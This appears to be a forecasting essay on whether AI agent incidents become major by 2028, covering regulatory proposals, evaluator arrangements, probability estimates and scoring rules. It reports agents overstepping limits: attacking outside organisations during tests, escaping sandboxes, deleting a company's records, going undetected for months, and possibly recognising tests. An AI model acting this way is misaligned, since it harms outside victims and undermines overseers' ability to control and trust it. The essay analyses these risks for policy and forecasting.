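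The body would first choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". It would update these regularly. Companies with such models would become "Frontier Labs", and the body would encourage them to publish technical details, protect their own computers, vet key staff and fund enough safety research. Models below the thresholds, such as those of a typical startup or university, would be exempt.

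Frontier labs would then voluntarily share new models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and check whether agents try to bypass safety guardrails or deceive people. They would replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months. The labs would help design the first tests, but later the reviewing body would write its own. It would keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

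Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Hassabis thought this stage could follow quickly. He did not explain how effective the tests would have to be, or who would decide.

If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs. Rivals that agree to hold back products may break competition law, which is one argument for giving the job to a body under federal oversight. By the autumn the idea had other supporters, including the president of the European Commission, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). A slowdown would give defenders more time before stronger agents arrived, but it would not affect the models already in use.

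The plan would work best against a released agent that oversteps while doing ordinary work. Reviewers who had run AISI's simulated challenges on Mythos 5 would have seen it attack outsiders in most runs, and under the compulsory version of the plan they could have kept it off the market. But AISI wrote those challenges only after the behaviour had turned up by accident. AISI then published its analysis of the causes 87 days after discovering the July attack, nearly three times as long as the 30-day maximum Hassabis proposed for a review. Reviewers can spot a problem faster than they can explain it, but 30 days is still a short time to find a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought to test for.

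Hassabis's plan would not have prevented the incidents he discussed in Dublin, because they all happened during tests and the review it proposes would come just before release. The new body would also run dangerous tests of its own and could have the same kind of accident as AISI.

Misuse of open models is another gap. Hassabis wanted the rules to cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, but the penalty for failing would be exclusion from the US market. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why rivals, notably China, would heed an American body. Exclusion would also not stop a gang from downloading an open model to attack an American hospital.

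Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a government agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Axios considered his position close to Hassabis's and saw the main difference in who would hold the authority. That difference matters if a model fails its review, because a body that depends on industry funding may hesitate to block its largest contributor's product.

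### Brakes, incident reports and more testing

Brad Smith went further than Hassabis in calling for laws. He told the Dublin audience that some companies needed to get over their allergy to regulation, The News International reports. The day before, he had urged industry and governments to "act with urgency" on safety standards the public could trust, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

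In a BBC interview, he proposed three measures that are more concrete than his slogans: an emergency brake, a legal duty to tell victims when an agent has broken into their systems, and approval by government evaluators before a frontier model's release (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*).

The brake would let people shut off or slow down an AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. Smith wanted it both at the company running the model and in the cloud infrastructure it runs on, so a cloud provider could presumably act if that company didn't. It could stop a malfunctioning agent at a power company before a short fault became a long blackout. But none of the agents in the year's known cases controlled anything like that, and a brake helps only after someone has noticed the problem. AISI acted quickly once it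 discovered its July incident, but by then the agents had been overstepping for about three days. Better monitoring would have helped much more than a faster switch. A criminal who runs a model on private machines can also leave the brake out.

The duty to tell victims would let them change passwords and close the route used in the first break-in, and so prevent a second, though it would not prevent the first. The state laws in California and New York have a different purpose, because they make developers report to officials.

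Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said competition was so fierce that companies did not seem to spend enough time and resources on testing their models, as quoted in Noovo Info's *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026). More testing would probably catch more bad behaviour before it reached customers. But the year's incidents happened during tests, so a company that doubled its testing without improving its sandboxes might also have twice as many accidents.

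### What was in force by December 2026

A U.S. executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The framework closely resembles the first stage of the plan Hassabis published a month later. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure, according to Axios.

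Smith called this approach "Regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). It was not much more transparent by early November, when the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government can evidently delay a model it considers dangerous, but outsiders don't know what it tests for, so they can't tell whether the tests would catch an agent that attacks strangers.

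The September pledges cover how companies run themselves. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. A good auditor might have noticed that a contractor had left a test network open to the internet, but the accord gives nobody outside the companies a legal right to demand a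 repair. It also doesn't bind foreign developers.

The European Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading AI developers. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said then that the Commission had not asked every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. In Dublin she spoke of requests to all the major AI companies, so either the Commission had sent more by then or she was speaking loosely.

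Companies must answer the Commission's formal requests. The Commission can also evaluate models, tell a company to take specific measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of annual turnover. These powers are much stronger than a pledge and could push a company to monitor its agents properly or protect its models from theft. They do not include the approval before release that Smith wanted.

The EU's powers may also not cover the kind of incident that happened in 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the day of the summit that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The doubt probably comes from the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't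 apply to testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could dispute whether that includes a test that reaches the real world by mistake. Virkkunen had said a few days before the summit that existing law can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). If the investigations end in an order or a fine, they may settle whether the Act covers these incidents.

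**Outside evaluators.** The day after Hassabis spoke, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

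These arrangements are the first clear examples of "more" after the Dublin speech. Evaluators with inside access can look at test environments, internal agents and monitoring, which a review just before release might not reach. METR had already found such access useful in its October review of an Anthropic risk report. After seeing examples that the public version left out, it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Unlike bank examiners, whose regulator can act on what they find, these evaluators can only advise and publish. The two agreements also leave out every other developer, including Google.

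The next table compares the main measures by the kind of incident they could prevent.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Accident during a test | Agent oversteps for a customer | Criminal uses an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sandbox | no general requirement | yes, if truly offline | no | no |
| Compulsory review before release | proposal | no | often | only with closed models |
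| Safety brake | proposal | limits damage after discovery | limits damage after discovery | only on a company's servers |
| Legal duty to tell victims | proposal | prevents repeats | prevents repeats | prevents repeats, if the developer finds out |
| US voluntary review | in force, tests secret | no | possibly | possibly, with closed models |
| White House accord | signed, no legal force | possibly | possibly | little |
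| EU enforcement | in force since August | legally uncertain | partly | partly, by making theft harder |
| Embedded evaluators | at two companies | partly | partly | little |

### Signs that the condition has been met

Pledges, budgets and new institutions are weak evidence of better security, because a company can announce all of them without stopping any attacks. The signs below concern how well systems are protected, and outsiders could check them if evaluators or regulators published the results. They would need to appear by about the end of 2027 to matter for most of the forecast window.

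**Faster detection.** In the year's known cases, detection took from three days at AISI to about seven months at Anthropic. It would be a large improvement if auditors confirmed that every frontier developer now catches an unsanctioned action within hours and can stop the agent at once. This would also help with agents working for customers, if the monitoring covers them.

Independent inspectors would need to confirm that developers and their contractors run hacking tests with no route to the internet, or with live supervision if a test needs internet access. The inspections would have to include contractors because outside firms had built or run the tests behind both Gemini's hacks and Anthropic's four incidents.

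Every new frontier model would need an attack rate near zero in independent challenges like AISI's, and show no sign of recognising them as tests. By October, Anthropic's newer models had come close to that rate but GPT-6 Astra had not, and it was unclear whether the Anthropic models had recognised the tests.

At least one large market would legally require frontier models to pass a safety review, with published criteria, before release. The best evidence that the review worked would be a developer changing and resubmitting a model that had failed. If every model passed, outsiders could not tell whether the models were safe or the tests were too easy.

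Stronger security would have to include stronger defences at likely targets. Hassabis spoke of securing AI systems, but even if developers did everything he asked, a gang could still use a downloaded model to shut down a water company. The most useful evidence about defences against misuse would come from hospitals and utilities that hire teams to attack them with current agents and publish whether their services kept running.

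## How likely the forecast is and how to score it

Hassabis gave no probability, so an insurer or hospital manager who wants to act on the warning has to estimate one. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often such events have happened so far, and then adjust it for expected changes.

### A base rate from one quiet year

No publicly known incident before the speech crossed even the low threshold of harm, but that doesn't make the risk zero. The usual way to estimate a probability from a record without incidents is to assume that they occur independently at a constant yearly rate, which makes them a Poisson process. If the rate is λ, the chance of no incident in t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>.

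Nobody knows λ, so the calculation averages over all possible values. It starts from the Jeffreys prior, a conventional choice that weights each rate by 1/√λ and leaves most of the work to the data. After T years without an incident, high rates look less plausible, and the average works out as:

P(at least one in the next t years) = 1 − √(T / (T + t))

After one year without a serious incident (T = 1), the formula gives a 29% chance of one in the next year and a 42% chance in the next two. It gives 44% for the whole forecast window, the 2.21 years from 14 October 2026 to the end of 2028.

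These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on T, the length of time agents have been around. One year is only a reasonable guess, based on Hassabis's remark in Dublin that the industry had entered the era of agents over the past year. Setting T to two years would give 31% for the window, and setting it to six months would give 57%.

The formula also gives the same chance for every threshold that nobody has crossed, although an incident that kills 50 people must be less likely than one that injures a single person. One fix is to assume that incidents causing ten times the damage are five times as rare. The three damage thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so the chance falls from 44% at the low threshold to 17% at the middle and 4% at the high. The factor of five is invented, and a factor of three would give 24% at the middle threshold and 10% at the high.

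The 44% estimate for the low threshold is probably too low, because that threshold was set just above the worst incident on record, which guaranteed a count of zero. If conditions stayed the same, the worst incident of the whole 3.21 years would be equally likely to happen at any point in them, so the chance of it happening in the forecast window would be 2.21/3.21, or 69%. But a new worst incident could still cause less than $10 million in damage, so the probability is likely between 44% and 69%.

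The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the calculation. More capable agents can do more damage per mistake, and more agents will make more mistakes even if each job is no more likely to go wrong. In June, a senior scientist at Google DeepMind made a similar point about agents on the web, saying that any system at scale will naturally fail (Montti, 2026, *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today*).

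The formula can handle a changing rate if T and t measure exposure to risk instead of calendar time. If the rate doubles every year, the past year carried the same risk as 0.72 years at October's rate, and the window carries the same risk as 5.25 years at that rate. The next table applies this to all three thresholds, still assuming that incidents reaching each threshold are five times as rare as those reaching the one below.

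| Threshold | Rate halves every year | Constant rate | Rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 44% | 65% |
| Middle | 7% | 17% | 36% |
| High | 2% | 4% | 12% |

The choice between the columns matters more than any statistical detail. Better security could halve the rate, and wider use of stronger agents could double it.

### How fast agents are improving

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate the human time for each task, then fit a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

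In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that rate continued, the horizon would grow about tenfold each year, to around 270 hours in November 2027 and 2,700 hours, more than a working year, in November 2028.

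The speed of this trend is better established than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks took human testers. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of that size would turn the factor of 100 into anything from about 67 to 170. The individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only four months of progress at the current pace.

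But the same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's best models are already well past 30 minutes, so the finding casts more doubt on comparisons with early models than on the recent pace.

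*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism. It compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's pace, horizons grow 33-fold in about a year and a half, so this gap alone would delay the danger without removing it. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predict. If that slower growth continues, agents at the end of 2028 will be far weaker than the simple extrapolation implies.

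METR's own results point to a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the AI-designed evaluations in METR's November tests was useful to its staff, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI likewise found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training works best. Much of hacking can also be checked this way. An agent can test whether a password works or, in a capture-the-flag exercise, whether it has found the flag. Hacking skills may therefore improve faster than the judgement an agent needs to notice that its target is a real company.

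### Why longer tasks don't translate directly into harm

An agent that can work for 270 hours won't do ten times as much damage as one that can work for 27, because many harmful acts are short and a longer time horizon adds little to the risk of those. Opus 4.7 didn't need weeks of uninterrupted work to delete a company's records, and a utility with a weak password would be at risk from today's models.

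Well-defended targets are different because breaking in takes many steps and someone is trying to stop it. METR's software tasks mostly have no opponent. A maintainer who gets suspicious, as one did in AISI's July test, changes the task partway through, and no benchmark measured in hours of uninterrupted work captures that well.

An agent with a 50% success rate also puts a bank's customers at risk of accidents, but criminals can tolerate its failures because they can try many targets. If an attack has three stages and the agent has a 50% chance at each, it succeeds against any one target only 12.5% of the time. But a gang that tries 20 similar targets has a 93% chance of getting into at least one, provided the attempts are independent.

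An agent that can attack may not do so. In AISI's simulations, the newer Claude models attacked outsiders much less often than Mythos 5 did. Defenders also get the same models as attackers, so some of the extra capability goes into finding and repairing flaws. The News International paraphrased Hassabis as arguing that the same weaknesses have bigger consequences as systems get stronger. That is right if the weaknesses stay the same, which is why he attached a condition.

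### Why METR thought the risk was low in July

The best outside support for Hassabis's explanation appeared six days after his speech. Anthropic had assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

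If the risk is low mainly because models are weak, it won't stay low for long while capabilities grow several-fold a year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. But the review by Jurkovic and colleagues covered one company, misalignment rather than misuse, and catastrophes, which are worse than the "major" incidents Hassabis had in mind. They also worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

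METR was a little more worried about AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up the company's work in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

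Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### What other forecasters expect

No prediction market or expert survey appears to have given a probability for the event Hassabis described. The available forecasts are for related events, mostly advances in AI capability.

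The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave the most alarming timeline. They warned in a joint statement that AI models able to launch major cyberattacks, which could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses, were "months – not years – away", according to the Australian research centre USSC. Its director of strategic technologies, Olivia Shen, took this to mean that breaches are inevitable. The agencies' access to classified evidence is a reason to take them seriously, but their job is also to warn people. Even if a model can launch such an attack, it will happen only if someone uses the model to do so or there is a serious failure of control.

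In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

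If Lifland and colleagues are right, Hassabis's remark that the systems "aren't that powerful yet" will be out of date well before his one to two years are up. Their forecast supports the column of the table in which the rate doubles every year, and perhaps an even faster increase. But it depends heavily on one uncertain estimate from one company, and Naam's data from OpenAI and Google are evidence against it.

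Axios reported that some industry figures expected a serious emergency within 6 to 12 months. They come closest to forecasting an actual incident, but as far as the reports show, they too gave no probability and didn't define an emergency. Their deadline is about October 2027, so it will provide a first check on this kind of warning.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, is more sceptical that anyone can give a good number. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the science of loss-of-control risk is at a very early stage and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. That is a good reason to give wide ranges but not to omit the number, because a company that connects an agent to its payment system has already judged the risk, at least implicitly.

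### Incidents since the speech

The biggest AI-related security scare between 14 October and early December involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites were patched. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

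By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

On this evidence, the PHP scare doesn't count at any threshold. The AI models helped researchers find the flaws, and nobody has reported that an agent exceeded its instructions. The decoys held nothing of value. The restrictions at the BBC and Wikimedia inconvenienced people, but the owners imposed them as a precaution, and an encyclopedia is not an essential service like a hospital. If a gang's agents later used the flaws against unpatched servers and shut down a water company, that attack would count as misuse from the date it began.

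The episode is still relevant to the forecast because it shows that current models can help find flaws in software that most of the web depends on. It also shows that, in at least one case, defenders used the models this way before attackers did. Hassabis could fairly cite it as another warning shot, and a sceptic could cite it as evidence that the defences work.

The events in the other prominent news, AISI's analysis of 23 October, don't qualify because the incident it covered was from July and the further attacks it described were simulations. No agent incident that began after the speech is publicly known to have crossed even the low threshold by early December.

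Seven weeks without a known incident lower the constant-rate estimate for the low threshold from 44% to 40%. Even that drop may be too large, because an incident may already have happened without anyone noticing. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own cases.

### A probability for each threshold

A second way to estimate the risk is to start from criminal cyberattacks, which already cause major disruption without agents. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led to a shutdown of several days at the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American East Coast. If five cyberattacks a year worldwide crossed the middle threshold, with or without agents, and agents carried out 2% of them largely by themselves, the chance of at least one such agent attack in the window would be about 20%. If agents carried out 10%, the chance would be 67%. Both shares are guesses,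 but agents could reach either one by taking over work that people do now, without causing a new kind of disaster.

About 40% is a reasonable estimate for a middle-threshold incident by the end of 2028. That is close to the table's figure for a rate that doubles every year and falls between the two estimates for crime. The evidence from METR supports a higher estimate, while Naam's data, the better behaviour of some newer models and the difficulty of proving in public that an agent did the work support a lower one. Estimates of 25% or 60% would also be defensible. By the same reasoning, about 70% seems right for the low threshold and about 10% for the high one.

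These are overall probabilities, whereas Hassabis was talking about the risk without better security. If the chance of adequate security is 20%, and such security would cut the risk of a middle-threshold incident to 20%, then an overall 40% corresponds to 45% without it:

0.45 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.40

The two figures are close because adequate security by this standard looks unlikely. If a reader gave adequate security a 50% chance, the overall figure would fall to about 33% under the same assumptions.

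### The resolution rules

A resolution rule sets out in advance what evidence would settle the question. The table uses the harm tests from the three severity thresholds and adds the evidence needed for each.

| Threshold | Example of sufficient harm | Evidence needed | Incident must begin by | Suggested probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | a loss of more than $10 million | a public statement by the victim, the developer or the agent's operator | 31 December 2028 | 70% |
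| Middle | an essential service for 100,000 people stops for a day | a finding by a public authority or court, or matching reports by two independent investigators | 31 December 2028 | 40% |
| High | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | an official investigation | 31 December 2028 | 10% |

More severe incidents require stronger evidence because large incidents nearly always get an official inquiry and small ones rarely do. In every case, the evidence must go beyond a newspaper headline about an "AI attack" and show that harm occurred and that an agent broke in and caused it largely by itself.

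An incident counts if the agent's first harmful action falls between 14 October 2026 and 31 December 2028, even if the harm reaches the threshold later. An incident that began before the speech doesn't count, even if it becomes public afterwards. An incident that meets a higher threshold also counts for the lower ones. The incident can involve either loss of control or misuse.

Scorers should publish a provisional result in January 2029 and a final one on 31 December 2029. The extra year allows for slow detection and inquiries. If an AI agent's role in an incident is still disputed at the final scoring, the incident doesn't count. This rule slightly favours the sceptics, but if disputed incidents counted, any unexplained blackout could fulfil the forecast.

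Three scorers who don't work for an AI developer could settle borderline cases by majority vote. They would need information that companies don't routinely publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot assessment of the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Regular assessments like this would make incidents less likely to go unnoticed.

### A worked Brier score

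The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened, so a lower score is better. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of a middle-threshold incident. If one occurs in June 2028, the score is (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. If none occurs by the end of the forecast window, the score is (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so the forecaster would do worse than that person if an incident occurred and better if none did.

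The square has a useful property. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q, the average score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term depends only on the event, and the second is smallest when the forecaster states the chance they actually believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and Fithian used a set of such rules to check time-horizon estimates. Someone who believed the risk was 40% but announced 80% to get a minister's attention would add (0.8 − 0.4)², or 0.16, to their expected score, so the rule discourages exaggeration.

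Nobody can calculate a Brier score for Hassabis's warning because he said "could" rather than giving a probability. A single score would also be weak evidence of anyone's judgement, since events that a good forecaster gives a 40% chance should still happen four times in ten. Scoring all three thresholds helps a little, but one huge attack would meet all of them at once. A forecaster who also gave probabilities for the end of 2027 would get some feedback a year earlier.

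Cotra's 2026 forecast of AI time horizons can be checked because she wrote down numbers and a date. In January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Yet METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then, but her January forecast may have been better than she thought in March. This is a reason to wait for the closing date before declaring a forecast wrong.

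### Whether a conditional warning can fail

No score can make the warning testable as Hassabis gave it, because he could always attribute two years without serious incidents to better security.

Scorers can avoid this problem by choosing the signs of stronger security now, before anyone knows the outcome. The preceding section lists five possible signs, including faster detection of agents that overstep their limits and tested defences at hospitals and utilities. Scorers could treat the condition as met if at least four have appeared by 31 December 2027 or the day before the first qualifying incident, whichever comes first. The warning then has four possible outcomes.

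| | Major incident by the end of 2028 | No major incident |
|---|---|---|
| Security not strengthened | supports the warning | counts against the warning |
| Security strengthened | outside the warning, and suggests the signs were too weak | no verdict |

Forecasters often cancel conditional bets when the condition fails, and the same rule applies in the bottom row. If security really improves and no major incident follows, the result doesn't count for or against Hassabis. But with fewer than four signs of improvement, he can't attribute the lack of a major incident to better security.

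Even that outcome wouldn't refute him, since he said only that incidents could become major. How much it should change a reader's mind depends on what he meant. Suppose the warning is worth taking seriously only if the risk of a major incident without better security is about 60%, while a sceptic puts it at 10%. If a reader initially thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, two calm years would lower their confidence in the higher one from 50% to about 31%, while a major incident would raise it to about 86%. Calm years are therefore weaker evidence than a major incident, and they wouldn't justify concluding in January 2029 that the warning was empty.

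It may be harder to find out whether the signs have appeared. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make structured claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after the summer's incidents, but outsiders have little evidence for judging whether that could be an important improvement or a minor one. The simplest rule is to count a sign only if the evidence for it is public. This would sometimes underestimate security, but companies could correct this by publishing what they have done.

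AISI has shown that an organisation can do so. After its July incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs the tests. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), it reported that it had made all three changes and listed what was left to do. Those changes came two weeks before the speech, so they don't count as the "more work" Hassabis asked for. A similar account from each frontier developer, confirmed by an outside inspector, would let scorers decide most of the condition without guessing.
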